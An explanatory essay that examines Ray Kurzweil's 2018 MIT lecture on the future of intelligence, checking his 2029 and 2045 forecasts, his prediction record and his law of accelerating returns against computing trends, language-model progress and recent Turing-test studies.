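# Ray Kurzweil's 2018 MIT Lecture "Future of Intelligence" and Its Forecasts

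## What did Kurzweil tell the MIT class in 2018?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer. His best-known forecasts are that computers will match human intelligence in 2029 and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their own intelligence by merging with machines. On 24 January 2018 he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to a short course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Many writers call it human-level AI. A 52-minute video of the talk and the questions was released that February as "Future of Intelligence". Kurzweil discussed topics ranging from the history of neural networks to the risk of catastrophe, but he said little about 2029 or 2045.

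Lex Fridman, an AI researcher at MIT, ran the course, 6.S099, as an engineering class open to anyone. In the opening lecture, he told students that he thought human-level AI was very far off, though perhaps only one breakthrough away, and warned them against futurism that ignores what existing systems do. He also announced that Kurzweil would speak that Wednesday at 1pm. The advance schedule, preserved in Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程* (2018), gives the same day and time but a different title, "How to Create a Mind", also the title of Kurzweil's 2012 book.

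Kurzweil enrolled at MIT in 1965 and later developed reading machines for the blind and commercial speech recognition. By 2018 he had spent five years as a director of engineering at Google, where he led about 45 people working on language. In *Future of Intelligence*, he recalled that he got the job after asking Google co-founder Larry Page, who had read Kurzweil's 2012 book, to invest in his weeks-old company. Page offered instead to buy the company and bring its work inside Google.

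### The talk

Kurzweil began with 1962, when he was 14 and wrote to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who spent a whole day with him at MIT. The field had already split between Minsky's symbolic school, which wanted to write knowledge down as logical rules, and the connectionists, who wanted machines to learn from examples through neural networks. These networks consist of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with training. Against Minsky's advice, Kurzweil then went to Cornell to see Frank Rosenblatt, who had invented an early neural network called the perceptron. It read Kurzweil's printed letters perfectly in Courier but failed when the typeface changed. Rosenblatt proposed feeding the output of one perceptron into a second and then a third, but according to Kurzweil, he had not tried this when he died nine years later.

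Deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, grew out of that idea. Kurzweil gave the other half of the credit to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. This is his claim that the capacity and price-performance of information technology grow exponentially, with new technologies taking over as old ones reach their limits. (Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation.)

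Kurzweil said deep learning still had the weakness of needing a great many examples, and quoted the motto "life begins at a billion examples". AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go, learned from about a million moves by strong players but became only a fair player. It passed the best humans after playing against itself, which gave it as much data as it needed. That method requires a good simulation. Go is easy to simulate because its rules fit on a page. Waymo's self-driving cars had covered 3.5 million real miles, enough to build a simulator in which they drove a billion more. Biology had no simulation as good. People can learn something after hearing it once or twice, which Kurzweil called "the remaining advantage of humans".

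He turned next to the neocortex, the thin outer layer of the mammalian brain, which he considers the seat of thinking. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had found the same repeating structure in every region of it, and Kurzweil drew on this finding in a 1962 paper. His hierarchical model, both a theory of the neocortex and a design for AI, consists of many small modules that each learn a simple pattern and feed the modules above. He said humans have 300 million modules of about 100 neurons each. By his account, human ancestors gained perhaps 20 percent more neocortex about two million years ago. Because the hierarchy narrows towards the top like a pyramid, this addition doubled or tripled the number of levels, and language, art and music followed.

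Kurzweil called language the "holy grail" of AI. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. Kurzweil endorsed it provided it is a "valid Turing test", meaning a long, searching conversation in which judges cannot reliably tell the machine from a person. He and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had spent six months debating the rules, since Turing's paper gives few. He argued that no language-processing trick would be enough to pass, so a machine would need the full range of human intelligence. As a sign of progress, he cited two systems that had slightly beaten the human average on an adult test of paragraph comprehension a week earlier. When he first came to Google, his team's attempts had failed at the third-grade version.

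The team's showpiece was Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests three short replies to an incoming email. Kurzweil said it used the hierarchical model, with deep learning inside each module. He doubted that a single large network would master language, because nobody could label a billion language examples. He also complained that such networks give answers without explanations, whereas an engineer could look inside the modules of a hierarchy.

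Kurzweil ended the talk with medicine. He said that within about a decade most people, or at least the diligent ones, would reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. He believed he had already reached it.

### The questions

The first questioner asked about combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Kurzweil saw no need for hand-written rules. He cited Cyc, a project to encode all of common sense as logic, in which fixing one thing would break three others. He said a network can act so reliably that it seems to follow a rule, and it can also learn the exceptions.

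Another student asked whether exponential growth would continue after the singularity. Kurzweil uses this term for the merger of biological and machine intelligence, which he dates to 2045 and says will multiply human intelligence enormously. He answered that the physical limits of molecular computing leave room for growth "well past 2045", up to trillions of trillions of times present capacity.

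He then raised the subject of jobs unprompted. By his figures, 38 percent of American workers were on farms and 25 percent in factories in 1900. By 2015 those shares had fallen to 2 and 9 percent, but the number of jobs had risen from 24 million to 142 million, and the new jobs paid eleven times as much in constant dollars. Nobody in 1900 could have named the new jobs, which Kurzweil called "the political problem". He said education had helped people keep up so far, and merging with AI would do so in future. He also said phones already work as "brain extenders" and will eventually go inside the body and brain. That would require a brain-computer interface, which passes signals directly between a brain and a computer.

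A student who had seen only exponential curves asked Kurzweil for an example of something that grows differently. He offered democracy, which has spread steadily but linearly, and said the price-performance and capacity of information technology "invariably" grow exponentially. When discussing software, he cited an Obama-era study of 23 engineering problems. He said that over a decade, better hardware had brought about a thousandfold gain, and better algorithms an average gain of about 26,000-fold.

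One questioner worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Kurzweil said he was an optimist and cited the safety guidelines that biotechnologists had agreed at Asilomar in California as a good precedent. He conceded that no subroutine could guarantee that an AI stays safe.

### The missing graphs

The published video of Kurzweil's talk probably omits a part of the session in which he showed slides. About five minutes in, he promised to come to the law of accelerating returns "a little bit later", but he never does in the video. At 38:24 in the timestamped transcript of *Future of Intelligence*, a student asking about other kinds of growth began by saying that Kurzweil had shown "many graphs", yet the video's description states that he used no slides in the entire recording. The last questioner referred to something Kurzweil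 had said about the exponential growth of software, which is also missing from the video.

The year 2029 does not appear in the transcript, and 2045 appears once, in the answer about the limits of computation. Kurzweil may well have discussed both in the room, but speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and the two published versions share the same text, so one can't be used to correct the other. The software garbled several names, turning Kapor into "Caper", Cyc into "Psych" and Courier into "carrier", but it seems less likely to have dropped a whole passage about 2029 without leaving a gap. Anyone who cites the MIT video for the 2029 forecast is therefore probably citing the wrong talk.

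### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil did give the year two months earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. A listing of the Council on Foreign Relations event (2017) dates this on-stage interview to November 2017. The interview includes much of the MIT material, even the joke that hiding under school desks had worked against nuclear war. It also includes an account of the law that is missing from the MIT video. Kurzweil described plotting the price-performance of computing from the 1890 census to 1980 and projecting the curve to 2050. He said that thirty-six years later it was "exactly where it should be".

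Kurzweil described how his forecast for human-level AI had developed. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted it would arrive between the early 2020s and the late 2030s. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he settled on 2029 as the year a machine would pass a valid Turing test. He recalled that experts at a Stanford conference held in response expected it to take hundreds of years, and that a quarter of them said it would never happen. He said the consensus was 50 years at a 2006 Dartmouth meeting and 20 to 30 years at a recent Asilomar conference. These figures are only weak evidence of a trend, because they come from his memories of three meetings and he has a stake in the forecast.

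The year 2045 comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and marks a different event. In *Singularity, Superintelligence, and Immortality*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil described 2045 as the year by which people will be able to multiply their intelligence "many millions fold". Reports often confuse the two dates. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded a range of futurists in *Futurist predictions*, quotes a headline in which Kurzweil predicts the singularity by 2029.

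### The forecasting record

Fridman introduced Kurzweil as a futurist with a "30-year track record of accurate predictions". The host at the Council on Foreign Relations had used the same words while reading from Kurzweil's biography, so the phrase seems to come from Kurzweil's own publicity.

This is based on Kurzweil's own scoring. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from the 1999 book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent. "Essentially correct" means that he expected the prediction to come true within a few years, which he argued deserves credit because he had forecast by decade. He also accused critics of picking out the failures and ignoring the rest.

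Some of his verdicts depend on a generous reading. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he scored this as true because people kept devices in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also scored "Most portable computers will not have keyboards" as true because he counted music players and cameras as computers. He had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the same book and scored 102 of them as correct or essentially correct, in a tally that IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces.

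Outsiders reached much lower figures. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers came from LessWrong, a community blog. Of their grades, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. For a second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, the figures were 30 percent and 57 percent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

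The forecasts for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that Armstrong ran a second round in May 2020, with 105 statements and 34 graders. About 24 percent of the grades were true or weakly true, and half were plainly false. The graders agreed perfectly on five statements, rating each one false. Forecasts about virtual reality did especially badly. Luu's 7 percent figure covers a different set of predictions, a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited alongside the 86 percent figure.

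All of these percentages are rough. Armstrong's graders scored a forecast of intelligent roads for long-distance travel separately from the remark that local roads would remain conventional, so Kurzweil could be wrong about the first and still get credit for the second. Nobody graded another forecaster from 1999 the same way, so the 42 percent has no baseline, though Armstrong suspected that most people would have done far worse at predicting 2019. Still, no independent grading comes near 86 percent, and outside graders marked more of Kurzweil's statements false than true, so "accurate" is too strong a word for his record.

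Kurzweil's 2010 essay came before both of Armstrong's rounds, so it answers earlier critics. Its best argument still applies, which is that a forecast that comes true a few years late is worth more than one that never does. Some readers on LessWrong have suggested that his picture of 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, forecasts made about ten years ahead took about twenty years to come true, which is a reason to treat 2029 as an approximate date. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that in both rounds Kurzweil overestimated change in hardware and biology and did much better on software. If that is right, his record supports his forecasts about AI more than those about longer lives.

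## Did AI advance for the reasons Kurzweil gave?

AI advanced after 2018 partly because computation kept getting cheaper, the reason Kurzweil gave. But higher spending and better algorithms contributed more, and the systems that learned to handle language were the kind of large single network he had argued against in the lecture.

### The law and its doubling time

In its simplest form, the law of accelerating returns describes a quantity that doubles at a fixed interval:

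P(t) = P0 × 2^(t/d)

Here P0 is the amount of computation a dollar buys at the start, t is the number of years since then, and d is the doubling time. Any forecast depends heavily on d. From the lecture in January 2018 to December 2026, t is about 8.9 years, so computation per dollar grows roughly 480-fold if it doubles every year, about 60-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and about 12-fold if it doubles every two and a half years.

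Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, derived the growth from two assumptions. The first is that the computing power a dollar buys, V, is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, W. The second is that engineers add to W at a rate proportional to V, because they use today's computers to design better ones. Together these make the growth of W proportional to W itself (dW/dt = kW), and the solution is an exponential. He then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes k grow too. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. (The formula printed in the essay for this case is a slip, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the equations do lead to a double exponential.)

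His data covered 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines used in the 1890 US census. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off, when the next takes over. He therefore expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the wider trend.

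Kurzweil continued to quote fast rates of improvement. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computation per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days and would do so again in 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017, he spoke of a "50 percent deflation rate", meaning that the same computation costs half as much each year. In 2026 he put the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold. That is about 56 doublings in 87 years, or one every 19 months, so his long-run average is much slower than a yearly doubling.

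The best recent measurements also show slower improvement. *Chip performance per dollar*, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Between 2023 and 2025 the result grew by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. A comparison over nine years gives much the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

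| Basis | Doubling time | Growth from January 2018 to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted by Kurzweil in 2001 | about 11 months, shrinking | about 800-fold |
| Price halving yearly, as quoted at the Council on Foreign Relations | 1 year | about 480-fold |
| Average since 1939, from Kurzweil's 2026 figure | about 19 months | about 50-fold |
| AI chips, at the rate measured by Epoch AI | 1.7 years | about 35-fold |

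Growth has been exponential, but not double exponential. The doubling time was supposed to fall below one year and has instead risen back towards two. Some of the shortfall may come from measuring performance against chip prices, which include Nvidia's high margins. Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays to have it made, offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar. Price-performance barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's newest generation, so it has reached Kurzweil's yearly rate but not sustained it.

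The difference matters for his dates. In 2001 he estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.4 million billion bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI's average. If each bit-operation counts as a full calculation, his forecast was about eight times too high after adjusting for inflation since 2001. Calculations on AI chips use several bits each, so the true gap is larger.

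### What drove the growth of language models

Most progress in AI since the lecture has come through large language models (LLMs). These neural networks learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train the leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all.

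Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, which, multiplied by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from cheaper chips, gives roughly the fivefold total. If chips improved at the same rate before 2023 as after, they account for about a factor of 10 in the 10,000-fold increase. The other factor of 1,000 came from companies spending more to run more chips at once and for longer.

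Better algorithms also contributed. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running models on standard tests and found that the price of reaching a given score fell between fivefold and tenfold a year for leading models. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5 a year, which leaves a factor of three to seven for better algorithms and other causes, such as competition between sellers. These figures measure the cost of using a model, so they can't simply be multiplied with the figures for training, but they suggest that algorithms improved faster than chips.

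How much of this counts as the law of accelerating returns depends on how broadly one reads the law. Cheaper computation is the part that Kurzweil plotted and used to set dates. He could fairly claim some credit for the rest, since the 2001 model includes growing expenditure and he said in 2017 that software also improves exponentially. But spending can't keep growing at its current rate for as long as Kurzweil's price-performance curve has continued. Epoch AI expects current trends to last through 2030, but if training costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year for another decade, they would end up about 275,000 times higher.

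### Why should ideas grow exponentially?

The last questioner at MIT accepted that hardware might improve exponentially because of the properties of matter and energy, but asked why ideas should too. Kurzweil answered that a good idea typically multiplies performance, by two or by ten, rather than adding a fixed amount.

That is true of many algorithms, but ideas also have to keep arriving at a steady pace. Kurzweil assumes this in his 2001 model, in which engineers gain new knowledge in proportion to their computing power, however much they have already discovered. If discoveries became harder to find, so that engineers gained knowledge only in proportion to the square root of their computing power, the same equations would produce growth with the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential.

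As evidence, Kurzweil cited the Obama-era study of 23 engineering problems, which he said found an average software gain of 26,000-fold in a decade. He probably meant *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Its passage on algorithms has neither of those numbers. It describes a production-planning problem, supplied by the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The passage gives one other example, a 30,000-fold gain in a related type of problem between 1991 and 2008.

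The advisers' report supports Kurzweil's general point that software can improve faster than hardware, but with much less evidence than he suggested. It covers one benchmark over 15 years, while he described an average of 23 benchmarks over ten years. A thousandfold gain in hardware over 15 years means a doubling every 18 months, but Kurzweil told the class that hardware had doubled about every year. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a study of how fast algorithms improve, cites the advisers' statement as an example of the "bold claims" made on the subject. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey of older data, some algorithms of the second type in the advisers' report doubled in speed roughly every year. But hardware accounted for about half the improvement in a set of physics simulations, even though the survey included these because their software had improved.

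### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 article that progress would bring diminishing returns. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience had barely begun and would have to speed up enormously, and he expected it to slow down. He and Greaves wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", a problem they called the complexity brake (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

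In his reply, *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in *The Singularity Is Near*. He defended the idea of a law of progress by comparing it to thermodynamics, in which the behaviour of a gas is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. He also argued that because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, the design of the brain can't contain more information than that, and most of its apparent complexity must be repetition. The genome's size does limit the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but it doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand, since a short program can produce very complicated behaviour.

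Allen may well have been right about neuroscience, but AI developers didn't have to wait for it. They took the third route and built LLMs from scratch, with little help from new discoveries about the brain. That also counts against Kurzweil, who in 2001 called reverse-engineering the brain "the most compelling scenario" for getting the software.

### S-curves and chess ratings

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts technology, has long objected that exponential growth in nature is usually the first half of an S-curve. The two look almost identical until growth begins to slow, so a good fit to past data can't show which one a trend is following. Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve but argued that the next one always takes over. He expected the limits of matter and energy to constrain growth only after the 21st century. The doubling time for computing has lengthened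 since 2001, which supports Modis on one point, but a doubling every 1.7 years is still far from levelling off.

At MIT, Kurzweil himself brought up a related objection from a critic, who had pointed out that the ratings of chess programs rise in a straight line. They passed the ratings of the best humans, around 2,800, when IBM's Deep Blue won in 1997, and kept climbing at the same rate. Kurzweil replied that the rating scale is logarithmic, so the progress is exponential.

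He was right about the scale. In the Elo system used for chess, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. But any straight line can be converted into an exponential this way, and the conversion leaves out the exponential growth in computing power that accompanied those steady gains. In Go, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that each doubling of hardware added fewer rating points than the last. LLMs show a similar pattern, with Epoch AI's index of their abilities rising in a straight line while training computation multiplies. Exponential growth in computing therefore doesn't by itself mean that intelligence grows exponentially.

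### The hierarchical model

Kurzweil thought AI needed his hierarchical model for language. In this model, when someone reads the word "apple", the lowest modules each recognise a simple shape, such as the crossbar of an A. They send their outputs up to modules that recognise letters, which feed modules for words, then phrases and ideas. In his 2012 book, signals also travel downwards, so after someone reads A, P, P and L, the module for E needs less evidence to respond. Kurzweil told the class that the brain stores every pattern as a sequence. As evidence, he pointed out that people who know the alphabet can't recite it backwards unless they relearn it in that order.

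Kurzweil thinks each module in the brain works much like a hidden Markov model, a statistical method he used for speech recognition in the 1980s. It treats a signal as a chain of hidden states and learns how likely each state is to follow the one before. This handles local variations well, such as a stretched vowel, but misses relationships between distant parts of a sentence. In Kurzweil's theory, the hierarchy of modules captures those relationships. The wiring between modules is there from birth, like the street grid of Manhattan, and learning switches particular connections on. He admitted that nobody fully understood how the neocortex chooses which connections to switch on, so the theory doesn't explain how the hierarchy forms.

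The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reviewed the book in *The New Yorker* in 2012 and objected that hierarchies of pattern recognisers were an old idea and that Kurzweil had not tested whether such a hierarchy could explain how people think. Kurzweil acknowledged in the lecture that many neuroscientists also reject the premise that every region of the neocortex works in the same way.

Smart Reply was the closest thing to a test of Kurzweil's explanation. In *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*, Strope and Kurzweil (2017) wrote that they had turned to hierarchical models because of how people understand language. An earlier version of Smart Reply already produced about 12 percent of the mobile replies in Google's Inbox app. The technical paper, *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017), describes a fairly simple method. One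 neural network turns an incoming email into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another does the same for each possible reply. The system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Training adjusts the networks so that this total is high for emails and replies that belong together. A fast search then finds the replies with the highest totals.

Henderson and colleagues reported that the system matched the quality of a network that writes replies word by word, while using a small fraction of the computation. This was an engineering success but is weak evidence for Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex, because the system chose among short replies rather than composing them, and its modules were ordinary neural networks.

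### Where the labels came from

Kurzweil's main argument against a single large network was that labelled data, such as pictures people have marked as cats, was scarce. He said annotating text wouldn't help because the annotation would be "more language that we can't understand".

LLMs avoid the problem by taking their labels from the text itself. Given "The cat sat on the", the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The text contains the answer, "mat", and training adjusts the network's connections to make that word more probable. If the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.2, its error is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the error to about 0.7. Training repeats this for each word, though in practice the units are often pieces of words. A book of 100,000 words provides about 100,000 labelled examples without anyone annotating it, so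 "a billion examples" is a small collection. Grammar, facts and the thread of an argument all help predict the next word, so learning them reduces the network's error.

Smart Reply already used a similar method. It was trained on emails and the replies people had sent, so users had supplied the labels without meaning to. Four months after the lecture, another Google team released Smart Compose, a feature closer to an LLM that suggested the rest of a sentence as a Gmail user typed (Wu, 2018). OpenAI published its first GPT model the following month. The later stages of training still use examples and ratings from people, but they require far fewer because the network has already learned most of what it knows about language.

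The resulting systems are much nearer to "one big massive neural net" than to Kurzweil's design. Most use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published seven months before he spoke. It has some hierarchy, since it stacks many layers of the same type and later layers build on the results of earlier ones, but nobody assigns words to one level and sentences to another. A mechanism called attention lets each word draw directly on any earlier word in the text, which does the job that Kurzweil had reserved for the hierarchy. Because training adjusts all the layers together, engineers can't open a module and read off what it has learned, as Kurzweil had promised they could with his design.

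Kurzweil was right that neural networks need far more examples than people do. An LLM is trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Once trained, though, it can often learn a new task from two or three examples in a prompt, which removes part of what he called humans' remaining advantage.

### What the lecture got right

Kurzweil was right to favor learned networks over hand-written rules. LLMs now handle both rules and exceptions in grammar, law and programming without anything like Cyc's database. He was also right to treat language as the main route to general ability. He came closer to predicting LLMs in his 2001 essay than in the lecture. In the essay, he wrote that neural networks, combined with other methods, would learn to read by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have computers "read all of the world's literature".

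Kurzweil's most useful prediction in the lecture was about self-generated data. AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, and he said the same approach "applies to math", because the axioms fit on a page or two. A computer can check a proof step by step against the rules of mathematics, just as it can use the rules of Go to determine who has won. A system can attempt huge numbers of problems, keep the proofs that pass and learn from them, with no human marking the answers. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way and in 2024 reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, two years before AI systems began proving famous conjectures. Programming works similarly, since a computer can run the code and test it.

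## Are human-level AI by 2029 and much longer lives on schedule?

As of late 2026, Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looks plausible, although no AI has yet taken the test he originally set for it. In the lecture he expected longevity escape velocity by about 2028, but he now says roughly 2032. The life expectancy of older people is rising at less than a tenth of the rate this would require.

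### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil spent six months debating the rules of a public bet with Mitch Kapor. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking, runs the bet. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins.

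Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure. A committee with one member for each side and a third in the middle chooses three judges and three human foils, the people who compete against the computer. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The foils must be strangers to the judges, and every candidate may invent a life story. The judges then label each candidate human or machine and rank the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

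- It fools at least two of the three judges into labelling it human.
- Its median rank is no lower than the median rank of at least two foils.

A median rank of 4 requires the top rank from two of the three judges, so only one candidate can have it. A computer with a median of 3 therefore always meets the second condition, and one with a median of 1 never does. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet this condition nine times in sixteen, so even a perfect imitation could fail a trial by chance. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

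Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money, but Long Now doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one. As of April 2026, the bet's page listed no sessions and no result.

Kapor (2002) argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* that people learn mainly from experience and that book learning builds on that experience. In his view, much of what people know about bodies, places and feelings has never been written down, so a computer that learned by reading, as Kurzweil proposed, would never acquire it. A smart judge could expose the machine by asking about "what the computer does not know and cannot know". Kurzweil answered in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that machines would have bodies too, both real and virtual. In his statement for the bet, he agreed that responding to emotion was the hardest part of the test, but he thought engineers would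 master it by reverse-engineering the brain.

### Turing tests since 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego produced the first good evidence that an AI can pass a three-party Turing test. They released the results in 2025 and published them in a journal in May 2026. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person. According to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), 126 students and 158 online participants took part. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56 percent, about level with the real people. In a later 15-minute version, GPT-5 scored 59 percent.

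These results depended on a prompt telling the models to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 percent. Judges tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so the models did well partly by seeming less capable than they are. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 percent, slightly above GPT-4o's 21 percent. Bergen concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

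That is awkward for Kurzweil, who told the MIT class that no language-processing trick would be enough. His defence is that a valid test must be long and searching. He took the same view in 2014, when contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, and he posted a transcript to show how poorly the chatbot conversed. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Gary Marcus, usually one of his critics, makes the same point about the new results in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, writing that fooling many people briefly "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours".

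Longer tests have given mixed results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit and put the judge and the human contestant in separate rooms at a New Zealand university. Conversations averaged about 14 minutes, and 36 of 37 judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. The researchers also ran the game Turing used as his benchmark, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges got that right. The model failed clearly, but it dated from 2023, and its prompt asked for formal answers of no more than two sentences. Judges who talked longer were not significantly more accurate, so the lack of a time limit probably doesn't explain why this model failed and GPT-4.5 had passed.

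Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran much longer games in Finnish, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because AI developers have far less Finnish than English to train on. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. The model therefore passed under the researchers' preregistered criterion, which was that judges do no better than chance. But each judge asked only about five questions on average, while also answering someone else's, and the researchers had told the model to match the length of the human's answers. With so few judges, the result also doesn't rule out that people have some ability to spot the model.

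The Finnish games offer some evidence on Kapor's argument. He expected machines to fail on bodily experience, but judges who relied on signs of it did no better than chance, though they relied on such signs in only 14 of 178 exchanges. Signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, helped a little. Judges did worst when they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Kapor may well be right that some human experience is never written down, but a model needs only enough knowledge of human experience to answer the questions judges think to ask.

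Imitating a specific person is harder, but it also looks possible. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and asked friends and colleagues to tell the two apart in chats of up to ten minutes. The judges chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that could be due to guessing. Speech is still harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified spoken dialogues correctly 73 percent of the time, but the bet uses only text.

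None of these experiments comes close to meeting the bet's conditions. In the five-minute games, each candidate got about two and a half minutes of the judge's attention, compared with two hours under the bet's rules. The judges also didn't have the standing or preparation that a committee representing both sides would probably look for. However, the models were all weaker than the best available in late 2026. The evidence suggests that AI can already pass an ordinary Turing test, but gives little idea of how it would do in a two-hour interview with an expert.

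### What AI could do by late 2026

The reading test that Kurzweil praised in January 2018 shows the risk of relying on any one measure. It was almost certainly the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. That month, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba gave exactly the expected phrase about 82.5 percent of the time, just above the human figure of 82.3. A system could often find the phrase by matching words in the question, without following the argument. Researchers had shown this in 2017 by adding a misleading sentence to each paragraph, which roughly halved the average score. In June 2018 the Stanford team added over 50,000 questions that the paragraphs don't answer, and a strong system's score dropped from 86 to 66 percent. Within about a year, new models scored higher than people on that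 version too.

AI has since gone far beyond finding phrases, and in some fields it has surpassed the best people. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems.

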